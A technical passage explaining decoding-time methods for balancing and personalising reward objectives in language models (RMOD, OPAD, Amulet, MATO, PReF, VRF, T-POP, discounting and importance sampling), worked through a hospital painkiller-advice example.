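In the painkiller example, let replies A, B and C be the candidate blocks, so that their values are their scores, with λ still at 1. The base model mostly sends people to the pharmacist, so its average helpfulness is 0.5 and its average caution is 1.5. The minimising weights are about 0.95 on helpfulness and 0.05 on caution. Tilting by these weights gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, and both averages become 1. Son and colleagues show that the optimal weights generally equalise the expected rewards in this way.

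In practice, the algorithm draws only 16 candidate blocks from the base model, starts with equal weights and adjusts them over a limited number of steps. It then appends the candidate with the highest weighted value, instead of drawing one at random from p. With the weights above, that candidate would be C, the reply with specific doses and a caution score of 0. The balance holds only on average over random draws, so always taking the top candidate loses it. In a longer reply, later blocks can compensate, because a bare dose lowers the predicted caution score, which shifts the weights back toward caution.

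These shortcuts may also explain a mismatch in how λ affects the weights. Son and colleagues found that a low λ kept the weights nearly equal, while a high λ concentrated them on the worst objective. The exact solution does the opposite in the painkiller example, where the weight on helpfulness falls to 0.72 at λ = 2. The algorithm takes smaller steps when λ is lower, so at low settings the weights probably stay close to their equal starting point.

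Son and colleagues tested RMOD with Google's Gemma-2-2B on prompts from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They measured the worst-case win rate, which is how often a guided reply's lowest score beats the lowest score of an unguided reply to the same prompt. With GPT-4o as the judge, RMOD won 59.1% of comparisons, and the same decoder with equal fixed weights won 57.6%. If GPT-4o judged all 1,024 test prompts, that gap is about one standard error of either figure. RMOD's advantage was larger when reward models scored the replies, up to 20% over the baselines, but its value functions had learned to predict those same rewards. On a dataset with five objectives, equal weights improved the other scores but lowered safety, which RMOD protected. RMOD also beat equal weights with up to ten objectives, although the worst score fell for both as objectives were added.

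Recomputing the weights adds little time. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, against 3.14 for the same kind of decoding with fixed weights. Drawing and scoring the candidates takes most of the time, since the unguided model took only 0.32 seconds. Son and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on RMOD's replies. The fine-tuned model won 57.9% of comparisons at the unguided model's speed, but changing its objectives requires training it again.

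Adding 5 to every caution score doesn't change the tilted distribution when the weights are fixed, but under worst-case weighting it can change which objective counts as worst. Worst-case weighting therefore requires the scorers to share a zero point as well as a unit.

### Turning a written preference into a reward

RMOD can't help with an objective that has no scorer, such as the hospital's wish for replies a twelve-year-old could follow. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, get a reward from the base model itself. Their method, OPAD, runs the model twice for each token, once with a written principle in the prompt ("use simple words") and once without. A token's reward is

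log π0(y_t | x, c, y_{<t}) − log π0(y_t | x, y_{<t})

where c is the principle. The reward is positive for tokens that the principle makes more likely. OPAD multiplies the prompted model's probability by exp(reward/β), so a smaller β means stronger steering. (The published reward also includes a term for the previous token, but it is the same for every candidate and cancels.)

Suppose there are two candidate words, and the principle raises the probability of the simpler one from 0.1 to 0.3. At β = 1, OPAD raises it further, to 0.62. OPAD uses the same formula as DeRa, but with a prompted copy of the model in place of a fine-tuned one and a strength s of 1 + 1/β.

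Zhu and colleagues say that OPAD requires a model that already knows enough to follow the principle, and that prompting alone must not be enough. Their justification also assumes that the principle describes what the user wants. If the principle is poorly worded, OPAD will exaggerate the flaws in its wording too.

*Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same two distributions but strengthens the preference by online learning, in which an algorithm chooses repeatedly and uses the scores from earlier rounds to choose better. The simplest rule, follow the leader, picks whatever would have scored best over all rounds so far, but it can switch abruptly between options when their totals are close. Follow-the-regularised-leader adds a penalty for moving far, which makes the changes gradual.

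Amulet applies this rule separately to each token, so it carries nothing over between tokens or requests. In each round, it chooses a whole next-token distribution. A token scores well if its current probability is high relative to its unprompted probability. Penalties keep the new distribution close to both the previous round's distribution and the original prompted one. A formula gives each round's result directly, so dozens of rounds add little time.

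That formula implies that every round's distribution has the form π0 · (π_c/π0)^s, where π_c is the prompted model and only the number s changes between rounds. It starts at 1, which is plain prompting. At the published settings it reaches about 4.5 after 20 rounds and 5.9 after 80, and it never stops growing. Amulet's optimisation therefore amounts to choosing a strength for the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that results improved sharply over the first 20 rounds, usually peaked between 40 and 80, and then declined. They suspect overfitting to an imperfect reward, which is consistent with the continued growth of s. Their proof that the process converges doesn't apply at these settings, because with their chosen penalty it requires a learning rate below 1/3 and they used 10.

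### MATO: starting from the user's weights

OPAD and Amulet treat the preferences in a prompt as a single signal. If the prompt lists four, they amplify all four together, including any imbalance in how the model responds to them. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, instead run the model once for each preference, with only that preference in the prompt. The surrogate reward for a token is OPAD's log ratio times a constant, and R_k is the sum of these rewards over the text so far. Before each new token, MATO sets

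w_k ∝ w_k(initial) · exp(−R_k/τ)

and rescales the weights to sum to one. These weights minimise Σ w_k R_k + τ KL(w ‖ w(initial)). This is RMOD's opponent again, except that it now pays a penalty for departing from the user's weights. No one has to train a reward model or a value function.

Suppose two preferences start with equal weights and have accumulated rewards of 3 and 1. At τ = 2, the factors exp(−1.5) and exp(−0.5) are about 0.22 and 0.61, which give weights of 0.27 and 0.73 after rescaling to sum to 1. At τ = 10, the factors are 0.74 and 0.90, and the weights are 0.45 and 0.55. A large τ therefore keeps the weights close to those the user set, while a very small τ gives nearly all the weight to the preference with the lowest accumulated reward.

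To choose the next token, MATO raises each single-preference distribution to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, as MOD does with fine-tuned models. It also multiplies in the distribution from a prompt that lists all the preferences with their original weights, which helps keep the text coherent. It then applies 80 rounds of Amulet's optimisation. MATO's settings are gentler, so by the same calculation these rounds bring s to about 1.9, close to its limit of 2.

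The surrogate reward is the weak point because it measures how much more likely an instruction made the text, which can differ from how well the text meets the preference. For example, one preference in Luo and colleagues' test data is correct grammar. A model that already writes correct sentences gives them nearly the same probability with or without the instruction, so R_k stays near zero and MATO would treat grammar as neglected. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that such offsets can distort the comparison between objectives. When they checked the surrogate against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it identified the best- and worst-served preferences correctly in 76% to 83% of cases.

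Since R_k is a running total, it also retains an early imbalance for the rest of the reply. In a trial on 100 requests, a moving average that gives older tokens progressively less weight raised the average preference grade from 2.76 to 2.88 out of 5.

### How much a prompt achieves without any of this

Luo and colleagues compared the methods on the 945 requests in the Multifaceted dataset. Each request comes with four equally weighted written preferences, covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. A judge graded every reply from 1 to 5 on each preference. The table gives the share of replies that scored at least 3 on all four, for two base models and two judges.

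| Method | Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o judging | Qwen3-8B, Claude judging | Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o judging | Llama-3.1-8B, Claude judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Preference prompt | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Amulet | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| OPAD | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| MATO | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.42 |

Writing the four preferences into the prompt produces most of the improvement, which is an obvious objection to using these more complex methods. With Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o judging, it raises the share from 0.43 to 0.70, which is 84% of MATO's gain. With Llama-3.1-8B and Claude judging, it matches MATO's full gain. MATO's lead over OPAD on Qwen3-8B is one percentage point, or about nine replies. Luo and colleagues give no error bars because, they say, a fixed random seed makes the results deterministic, but another seed might give a different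 ranking. Amulet does worse than the plain prompt in every column. Luo and colleagues attribute this to Amulet being designed for one preference at a time, and the large exponent may also contribute.

Prompting is also faster. With four preferences, it takes 0.06 seconds per token, compared with 0.11 for OPAD and 0.24 for MATO. Running MATO's copies of the model in parallel cuts its time to 0.12 seconds. A 500-token reply takes 30 seconds with prompting and two minutes with MATO, or one minute if the copies run in parallel. Luo and colleagues concede that prompting may be the better choice for two to four preferences when speed matters.

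MATO compares better when there are more preferences. With six, its average grade was 3.88, against 3.65 for OPAD and 3.51 for the prompt. With ten, MATO averaged 3.15, OPAD 2.99 and the prompt 2.97, and MATO took 0.56 seconds per token, or 0.15 when run in parallel. The prompt also helped the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, less. It raised the share of replies meeting all four preferences from 0.14 to 0.19, while MATO raised it to 0.27.

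Prompting did less well in Amulet's own tests, which used one preference at a time. Asking Llama-3.1-8B for creative replies raised the average reward-model score only from 0.33 to 0.34, while Amulet reached 0.56. The reward model graded how well replies followed instructions, and GPT-4o also preferred Amulet's replies overall. So how much of the gain a prompt alone can provide depends heavily on the model, the preference and the measure.

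High preference grades don't guarantee a good answer either. One request was for a sentence using the words "bench", "kid", "line", "ride" and "sit". MATO's reply opened with "The bench kid line ride sit", followed by a description of children playing. It received grades of 4, 5, 3 and 4, so it counted as meeting every preference. Luo and colleagues also graded helpfulness on the original requests separately, where MATO had a clearer advantage over OPAD. With Llama-3.1-8B, OPAD lowered the helpfulness grade from 4.08 to 3.58, while MATO scored 4.11.

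None of these comparisons isolates the effect of moving the weights, because MATO also amplifies the prompts. An ablation with Qwen3-0.6B on part of the dataset separates the two. Fixing the weights at the user's values lowered the share of replies meeting all preferences from 0.27 to 0.26, and the average of each reply's lowest grade from 1.87 to 1.80. Removing only the amplification lowered the share to 0.24. With neither component, the share was 0.21 and the lowest grade averaged 1.62. Moving the weights therefore raised the average lowest grade by 0.21 without amplification but by only 0.07 with it. Amplification alone raised it by 0.18, most of the 0.25 gain from using both.

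### When the user wants an imbalance

Protecting the worst-served objective can override a user's request for an unbalanced reply, such as one with weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for caution. RMOD doesn't use the requested weights, since it starts every block from equal ones. MATO starts from the requested weights but can undo the preference they express. At the published setting, τ = 1, accumulated rewards of 3 for helpfulness and 1 for caution change the weights to 0.35 and 0.65. The four-to-one preference disappears once the accumulated reward for helpfulness leads by τ log 4, or about 1.4 at τ = 1, which could be a small lead for a sum over hundreds of tokens.

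Son and colleagues respond that some objectives, such as safety, should never fall below a certain level. That is a good reason to set a floor, but max-min weighting keeps favouring the lowest score even after that score is acceptable, and the lowest score need not be safety. If someone asks for help with a crime, a refusal scores badly on helpfulness, so the weights shift to favour answering. The same happens in the painkiller example, where helpfulness gets 95% of the weight because the base model is cautious. A constraint on the safety score expresses the aim more directly, and Son and colleagues point to other work that lets users specify such constraints.

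MATO's users have more control, because they can raise τ or give an objective an initial weight of zero, which the formula never changes. There is also some evidence that replies still reflect the weights users request. Luo and colleagues varied the requested balance between helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2, and MATO's replies, as scored by reward models, covered the range of trade-offs better than those from prompting or OPAD. In one example with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the favoured preference ended with the higher surrogate reward. However, Luo and colleagues chose τ = 1 because it gave the best results on the Multifaceted data, where every request weights its preferences equally. A hospital that wants to keep a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness would have to tune τ on requests with unequal weights.

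## Learning new weights from feedback

RMOD and MATO change the weights automatically, but someone still has to name the objectives or write down the preferences, and often nobody does. For example, the ward staff might never ask for fuller answers but start choosing the fuller draft whenever the assistant offers two. The system then has to infer the new weights from those choices.

### A personal reward with few numbers to fit

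Most methods for this use reward factorisation, which writes the reward of person u as

r_u(x,y) = w_u · φ(x,y) = Σ_k w_{u,k} φ_k(x,y)

Here φ is a neural network that gives each reply a short list of scores, called base rewards. Developers train it once on choices made by many people and then freeze it. For a new user, or an existing one whose priorities have changed, the system fits only that person's weights, w_u, which are typically fewer than ten numbers. The weighted sum of base rewards then guides generation like any other combined reward, but it can express only what the base rewards measure.

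The fitting relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies ordinary reward models. It gives the probability that the person prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ as σ(w_u · d), where d = φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₂). Let A_s be 1 if the person chose the first reply in comparison s and 0 if they chose the second. The log-likelihood of all their choices is

Σ_s [A_s log σ(w_u · d_s) + (1 − A_s) log(1 − σ(w_u · d_s))]

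The fitted weights maximise this sum minus a penalty, (β/2)‖w_u‖², which keeps them small until there is enough evidence. Since φ is frozen, this is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best answer. Leaving out the penalty, one gradient step after one choice is

w_u ← w_u + η (A − σ(w_u · d)) d

where η is the step size. The bracket is the gap between what the person did and what the model expected.

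Suppose the base rewards are helpfulness and caution, with weights of 0.5 each, and the staff compare reply C (specific doses, scores 2 and 0) with reply A (ask a pharmacist, scores 0 and 2). The score difference d is (2, −2), and the model gives C a 50% chance of being chosen. The staff choose C. With η = 0.2, the weights move to 0.7 and 0.3. The model now gives C a 69% chance, so a second identical choice moves the weights less, to 0.82 and 0.18. If the staff had chosen A the second time, the weights would have moved further, to 0.42 and 0.58, because the model had given A only a 31% chance.

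Fitted weights need not sum to one, and in some methods they can be negative. Someone who always picks the fuller reply ends up with larger weights than someone who picks it six times in ten. Doubling w_u has the same effect on the tilted distribution as doubling λ, so people who choose consistently get stronger steering unless the developers rescale the weights.

### PReF: choosing which comparisons to ask for

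*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system of this kind called PReF. They mainly wanted to ask each new person as few questions as possible.

A comparison is informative only about the direction d in which the two replies differ. If both are equally cautious, the choice reveals nothing about how much the person values caution. PReF tracks what it has learned in a matrix,

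H = βI + Σ_s σ′(w_u · d_s) d_s d_sᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. Its uncertainty about a new pair is √(dᵀH⁻¹d). In the painkiller example with β = 1, this starts at 2.83 for the pair C and A. After one comparison, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it falls to 1.72. For a pair in which one reply is two points better on both scores it is still 2.83, so PReF would ask about such a pair next. It doesn't have to find one ready-made. It calculates the direction of greatest uncertainty and steers the language model to write two replies that differ in that direction.

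With this selection, PReF needed 15 comparisons to reach results that took more than 40 with randomly chosen pairs. The proof behind the uncertainty measure contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of base rewards, but it is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect which pair PReF picks.

Training φ is harder than fitting w_u because both are unknown at that stage, and many combinations of the two fit the same choices. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the choices in a table with one row per person and one column per pair of replies, use a standard matrix factorisation as the starting point, and refine it by maximum likelihood. This requires many people to judge the same pairs, which is not the case in most datasets of human preferences. Most of their experiments therefore use language models to simulate users.

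In one such experiment, each simulated user had two traits, such as a liking for short or informal replies. PReF's replies beat the unpersonalised ones 77% of the time after 5 comparisons, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. Another experiment used PRISM, a dataset of preferences from about 1,500 people around the world, to which the researchers added simulated judgments. When the prompt included participants' written descriptions of their preferences, the replies beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. PReF's replies did so 76.7% of the time after 5 comparisons and 80.2% after 10. People's choices may therefore reveal preferences that their descriptions leave out, though this rests on language models' judgments of the replies.

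Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons to fit the weights, then 15 more between a personalised reply and GPT-4o's default one. The volunteers preferred the personalised reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This result is encouraging, particularly since φ came entirely from simulated users, but it doesn't prove that each volunteer's own weights caused the improvement, because steering can also add qualities that nearly everyone likes. In all these tests, the preferences were unknown at the start and stayed fixed.

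### How much of a preference is individual?

One way to check is to compare a person's own fitted weights with weights that everyone shares. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, did this by splitting the weights into two parts,

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

where w̄ is common to the whole population and δ_u is the individual's departure from it. Setting every δ_u to zero then measures what the individual part contributes.

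They compared this method, RBD, with LoRe (low-rank reward modelling), an earlier method from Bose and colleagues (2025). LoRe takes a frozen reward model's internal representation of a reply, a list of several thousand numbers, and learns K directions in it to serve as base rewards. Each person's weights on these rewards must be non-negative and sum to one, so with a single direction everyone has the same reward. RBD allows negative weights, so one direction can represent both people who like a quality and people who dislike it. On simulated users with opposed tastes, LoRe with one direction predicted 51% of choices, which is about chance. RBD predicted 89% with one direction, and LoRe needed two to match it.

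LoRe's published accuracy is not reliable. Eldagla and colleagues found that its released code formatted chosen replies as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the rejected reply from its punctuation. When they fixed this, accuracy on held-out choices fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model that LoRe is meant to improve. They report that the bug affected the published figures, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers.

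RBD predicted real human choices about three percentage points more accurately than the pretrained model, but the entire gain came from the shared weights. In the Community Alignment dataset, removing the individual part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, even for people who had made more than 250 comparisons. The result was similar on PRISM.

New users didn't benefit either. The researchers fitted the shared weights on 140 people, then learned only δ_u for 60 others. After five comparisons, predictions with the individual weights were 1.2 points worse than with the shared weights alone. With more comparisons, the difference disappeared.

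The method can find individual preferences when they are strong enough. With simulated users, each user's own weights predicted their choices about 40 points better than another user's weights did. When Eldagla and colleagues planted two opposed preferences in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They note that the original data could still contain weaker preferences, or ones their representation doesn't capture.

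PReF's simulated users each have two pronounced traits, so they are closer to the planted preferences than to the real ones. This may explain much of the difference between the two sets of results. A ward that switches firmly to fuller answers would probably also produce a clear signal, but a slight change in one nurse's taste might not be detectable.

### Representing uncertainty about the weights

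With only a few comparisons, many different weights fit almost equally well, and PReF steers by the single best fit. Variational reward factorisation, or VRF, instead represents each person as a Gaussian distribution. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, train an encoder that turns each comparison into a Gaussian with mean μ_i and variance σ_i². The system combines them by

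μ_u = Σ(μ_i/σ_i²) / Σ(1/σ_i²)  and  σ_u² = 1 / Σ(1/σ_i²)

so comparisons with a smaller variance count for more. Each base reward has its own Gaussian too, and the closer it is to the person's, the more weight that base reward gets.

VRF also makes less confident predictions when the base rewards disagree about a pair. If μ is the weighted average of the differences φ_k(x,y₁) − φ_k(x,y₂) and v is their weighted variance, the predicted probability is σ(μ/√(1 + πv/8)). For replies C and A with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, μ is 0.8 and v is 3.36, which lowers the predicted chance of choosing C from 69% to 63%. A drawback is that disagreement between the base rewards isn't quite the same as uncertainty about the person, so predictions would still be less confident for someone who is known to value helpfulness and caution equally.

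Lee and colleagues tested VRF on PersonalLLM, a set of simulated users, at its most diverse setting. VRF predicted 95.1% of choices for people who weren't in the training data, compared with 90.5% for a single reward model for everyone and 81.1% for PReF. PReF did better than the single model on people who were in the training data. The gain was smaller on PRISM, where VRF predicted 61.6% of new users' choices and the single model predicted 60.2%. VRF's probabilities matched the observed frequencies much more closely on PRISM, with an average calibration error of 0.027 against 0.084.

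VRF estimates a person's weights in 0.6 milliseconds because it needs no optimisation for each person, while PReF, LoRe and a similar method take 83 to 114 milliseconds. All four methods must also run the language model on the comparisons. A system could easily recalculate VRF's weights after every choice.

But the formula for σ_u² is poorly suited to changing preferences because it doesn't depend on whether the comparisons agree. Two comparisons with variances of 1 combine to a variance of 0.5 whether their means are 1 and −1 or both 1. If the staff reverse their preferences, their new choices can reduce the estimate's variance while its mean is still halfway between the old preference and the new one. Lee and colleagues tested only fixed preferences and left changing ones to future work.

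### T-POP: learning during ordinary use

PReF learns a person's weights in a separate round of questions. In ordinary use, each draft the assistant learns from is also an answer the person needs, so the system has to balance learning against usefulness.

This is a bandit problem, a kind of online learning in which the algorithm gets feedback only on the options it picks. In a dueling bandit, it picks two options each time and learns only which one the person prefers. It can exploit by offering what has worked so far, or explore by trying something uncertain. Without exploring, it might never discover that the staff now like longer replies, but if it did nothing else, it would keep giving them poor replies.

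*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by writing both drafts at once, token by token. For the first draft, the system uses essentially ARGS's rule with the learned reward. For the second, it adds a bonus for tokens whose effect on the reward is still uncertain. The bonus is large when the second draft differs from the first in ways that previous pairs have not tested. The user picks a draft, and the system retrains the reward model on every choice so far. It can do this in the background while the old reward model handles the next request.

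T-POP retrains a small neural network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units on top of a frozen text-embedding model. Qu and colleagues don't give the network's total size, but with the embedding model's standard output of 1,024 numbers, it has about a million parameters. That is far fewer than the frozen generator's 7 billion but far more than PReF's short weight vector, w_u. The larger network can learn rewards that aren't combinations of a few base rewards, but a few dozen choices must determine all its parameters, with only a penalty on their size to prevent overfitting.

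In the experiments, GPT-4o simulated users who wanted replies to be creative, verbose, concise or uplifting, for up to 100 rounds. T-POP didn't know the user's preference at the start, and the preference never changed. Most of the improvement came within 20 rounds. Scores peaked between rounds 40 and 60 and then stayed level or fell slightly, which Qu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B and a user who wanted concise replies, T-POP scored 0.56 on a separate reward model after five choices, 0.63 after ten and 0.66 at the end. A prompt asking for concise replies scored 0.44, and Amulet scored 0.67 with no feedback.

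T-POP outperformed Amulet on the other two models, by an average of 20% and 28%. Still, when the user can put the preference into words, T-POP's advantage depends on the model. T-POP also takes 23 seconds per request, twice as long as Amulet.

Exploration helped T-POP. After 20 rounds, it scored 0.64 with its uncertainty bonus, 0.57 with extra randomness in the second draft instead, and 0.51 when the unguided model wrote that draft.

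Qu and colleagues also reversed some of the simulated user's choices to imitate mistakes. The gain in the table is the improvement over an untrained reward model, relative to the improvement with correct feedback.

| Reversed choices out of 100 | Score | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 | 100% |
| 17 | 0.651 | 98% |
| 37 | 0.649 | 97% |
| 49 | 0.610 | 78% |
| 68 | 0.553 | 50% |
| 89 | 0.493 | 20% |
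| Untrained reward model | 0.451 | 0% |

They interpret this as robustness to moderate noise, but the lower rows show that some of the measured gain must come from something other than the user's preference. With 49 of 100 choices reversed, the feedback contains almost no information about what the user wants, yet most of the gain remains. With 89 reversed, the user is in effect asking for verbose replies, yet the output still scores higher for conciseness than with no training.

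In a related test, the closest they come to testing a change of mind, they reversed about 60% of the choices in only one third of the session. Reversing choices in the last third had no effect on the score, which stayed at 0.656. That is reassuring if the reversals are mistakes, but if the user had really changed their mind, the system would have been just as slow to respond.

### Discounting old choices

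T-POP refits its reward model to the whole history with equal weight on every choice, and PReF does the same with w_u. Both therefore adapt slowly after an abrupt change. Suppose the staff have made 100 choices under their old priorities and 22 under the new ones. In a plain average, the old choices still have 100/122, or 82%, of the weight.

The usual remedy is to multiply each choice's term in the log-likelihood by γ^a, where a is the number of choices made since and γ is a discount factor below 1. At γ = 0.9, the latest choice has weight 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. After 22 new choices, the old ones together make up about 0.9²², or 10%, of the total weight.

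Discounting makes the estimate noisier. As choices accumulate, their effective sample size levels off at (1+γ)/(1−γ), which is 19 at γ = 0.9. Suppose the staff used to choose the fuller draft 30% of the time and now choose it 70% of the time. After the 22 new choices, the plain average would be about 0.37, with a standard error of 0.04. The discounted average would be about 0.66, much closer to the current rate, but with a standard error of 0.10. If the staff's preference had not changed, the plain average would have been the better estimate.

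Discounting older feedback leaves less usable data, which is a strong argument for fitting few parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues needed 10 to 20 well-chosen comparisons to fit w_u, and a discount of 0.9 leaves the equivalent of 19 comparisons. A network with a million parameters can lose less data before its fit suffers.

Developers also have to decide whether to discount old choices by the number of newer choices or by the number of days that have passed. If the staff give feedback once a month, discounting by count keeps year-old choices influential, while discounting by day may leave almost no data for fitting the weights.

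### Non-stationary DPO, a precedent from training

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) tests discounting in a method that retrains the model. It modifies DPO to weight each training comparison by γ^(T−t−1), where t is when someone made the choice and T is the present. Applying the same discount when refitting w_u would take much less computation.

In these experiments, the preferences changed within the training data. In one dataset, the choices came from one reward model at first, then from another with different standards partway through 100 time steps. In another, survey answers shifted gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The researchers then tested how well each trained model predicted choices at the end.

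On the survey data, discounting raised accuracy from around 55% to over 60%. The gap reached 20 percentage points when preferences switched late and the switch affected most of the comparisons, leaving few examples of the new preferences. Discounting did no harm when preferences had not changed. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could learn about the change itself, made little difference.

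Some of these results depend on knowing in advance when preferences will change, which a hospital, for example, wouldn't know about its staff. In the experiments that switched from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues set γ to 1 − log(100)/(100 − c), where c is the time of the switch. A switch at step 80 gives γ = 0.77, which leaves the oldest choices with under 1% of their original weight. The experiments with two reward models were a fairer test because γ stayed at 0.95 regardless of when the switch came. In a small synthetic experiment, final accuracy was similar for any γ between 0.5 and 0.9, though low values needed more training steps.

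What a user wants can also change within one conversation. In *Overcoming State Inertia*, Liao (2025) describes a user who says they love spicy food and, ten turns later, mentions a stomach ache. Liao's method, which also involves training, reduces the model's attention to older turns. At the published settings, attention to a turn is multiplied by about 0.94 for each later turn, before rescaling. This is also discounting, but of the conversation's text rather than a record of choices. Liao exempts the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, so that safety rules don't fade. A hospital that discounts older feedback would want a similar exemption for the one time a doctor rejected a dangerous dose.

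### What a guarantee requires

Bandit researchers measure success by regret, the total reward lost compared with the best choice. Qu and colleagues cite a proof that, for methods like T-POP's, regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. That result is for a fixed preference and doesn't cover T-POP's token-by-token generation. They also cite a proof that covers token-level choices, but only for simpler linear rewards and under an extra condition on how rewards change as a text grows.

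When preferences change, ordinary regret can be misleading. Suppose the staff want short replies for 50 rounds and full ones for the next 50, and a reply earns 1 if it suits them and 0 if not. A system that always writes short replies earns 50. So does the best fixed policy, so the regret is zero, even though every reply in the second half was wrong. Dynamic regret compares each round with the best choice for that round:

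Σ_t [r_t(y_t*) − r_t(y_t)]

where r_t is the reward at time t, y_t is what the system wrote and y_t* is what would have been best. In the example it is 50.

No algorithm can keep dynamic regret low if preferences can change arbitrarily. If the staff flipped a coin before each round to decide which kind of reply they wanted, their past choices would not help predict the next one, and any system would lose half the available reward on average. The average loss can approach zero only if the total amount of change grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

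Proofs usually express this limit as a variation budget. Son and colleagues require that Σ‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t‖ ≤ B, where θ_t are the parameters of the best policy at time t. This allows large sudden jumps if the sum stays within B. They bound the regret at the final time step, not dynamic regret, and their bound is proportional to B^{1/2}/n^{1/4} for n comparisons. Quadrupling B therefore doubles the bound, and halving the bound takes sixteen times as many comparisons. Their γ also depends on B, which they assume is known in advance.

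Discounting fails when preferences change too quickly. If the ward's priorities change after every ten choices, then at γ = 0.9 the choices from before the latest change always have at least 35% of the weight. Lowering γ to 0.8 reduces that minimum, reached just before the next change, to 11%. But it also reduces the effective sample size to 9, slightly below the minimum of 10 comparisons in PReF's range.

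## Reweighting samples after the reward changes

Old replies can still be useful after the reward weights change. Suppose the hospital has stored 100 replies to the painkiller question, drawn while helpfulness and caution counted equally, and then changes the weights to 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for caution. Many of the stored replies would still be acceptable, but they should now appear in different proportions. The system can correct the proportions by giving each reply a sampling weight, without generating new replies.

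### Importance sampling

The correction comes from importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating averages under one distribution from samples of another. Let q be the target distribution, p the distribution that produced the samples, and f any quantity of interest, such as whether a reply names a dose. Then

E_q[f] = Σ q(y) f(y) = Σ p(y) · (q(y)/p(y)) · f(y) = E_p[(q/p) f]

So each sample from p should count in proportion to q/p. This gives less weight to replies that p produces more often than q does, and more weight to replies that p produces less often.

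Here p is the base model tilted by the old reward, and q is the base model tilted by the new one. π0 appears in both and cancels. The two normalising constants are the same for every reply, so they cancel too once the weights are rescaled to sum to one. This leaves

W_i = exp(λ(r_new,i − r_old,i)) / Σ_j exp(λ(r_new,j − r_old,j))

which needs only two scores per reply. If λ changes as well, the exponent becomes λ_new r_new − λ_old r_old. For replies from the unguided base model r_old is zero, and picking one at random by weight is then the same as soft best-of-N.

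With equal weights and λ = 1, the 100 stored replies would on average contain 60 of A (ask a pharmacist), 30 of B (general guidance) and 10 of C (specific doses). The old combined rewards were all 1, and the new ones are 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6. The unnormalised weights are therefore exp(−0.6), 1 and exp(0.6), or about 0.55, 1 and 1.82. The three groups then hold 41%, 37% and 22% of the total weight, the same as their probabilities under the new tilted distribution. Before changing the live system, the staff could see that about one reply in five would name a dose.

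The stored replies must answer the same prompt, so reuse suits questions that recur or a batch of candidates still in progress. The replies must also come from the old tilted distribution. Best-of-N returns replies from a different distribution, so a system that uses it should store all N candidates and weight them as base-model draws. A token-by-token method can record the probability of each token it chose and use the product of those probabilities as p.

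### How quickly the samples run out

Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, 1/ΣW_i², which is N when all N weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single sample has all the weight. In the example it is 81 out of 100. It would have been 45 if both the old and the new λ had been 2.

A simple model shows how fast the usable fraction can fall. Suppose the difference r_new − r_old is normally distributed across the old samples, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average unnormalised weight is then exp(λμ + λ²σ²/2), and the average squared weight is exp(2λμ + 2λ²σ²). For a large set, the usable fraction is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight, which is exp(−λ²σ²).

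| λσ | Effective samples out of 1,000 | Old samples needed for 100 effective ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 779 | 128 |
| 1 | 368 | 272 |
| 2 | 18 | 5,460 |
| 3 | effectively 1 | 810,000 |

The collapse is steep because the new target is centred on replies whose reward difference is λσ standard deviations above the old average. At λσ = 3, only about 1 in 740 old replies has a difference that large.

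An effective sample size calculated from real samples can be misleadingly high compared with this. At λσ = 3, a set of 1,000 would typically give an effective sample size of about ten, because the set is missing the rare replies that should hold most of the weight. Weighting also can't add a reply that the set lacks. With ten stored replies instead of 100, there is a 35% chance that none of them is C.

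Even so, the calculation helps decide whether to generate again, and it only requires scoring the existing samples. A modest shift between two existing scorers will often leave enough usable samples. A new scorer only weakly related to the old ones, such as one for reading level, is likely to make σ large, in which case the system needs new samples.

### Changing the target gradually

When a change of reward is too large for one step, tempering can split it into smaller steps by using a series of intermediate targets. These can use the reward (1−β) r_old + β r_new, with β rising from 0 to 1. If the hospital moves from weights of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, the intermediate targets are the tilted distributions for weights such as 0.6 and 0.4, then 0.7 and 0.3. A change with λσ = 3 becomes three changes with λσ = 1, each of which keeps 37% of the samples.

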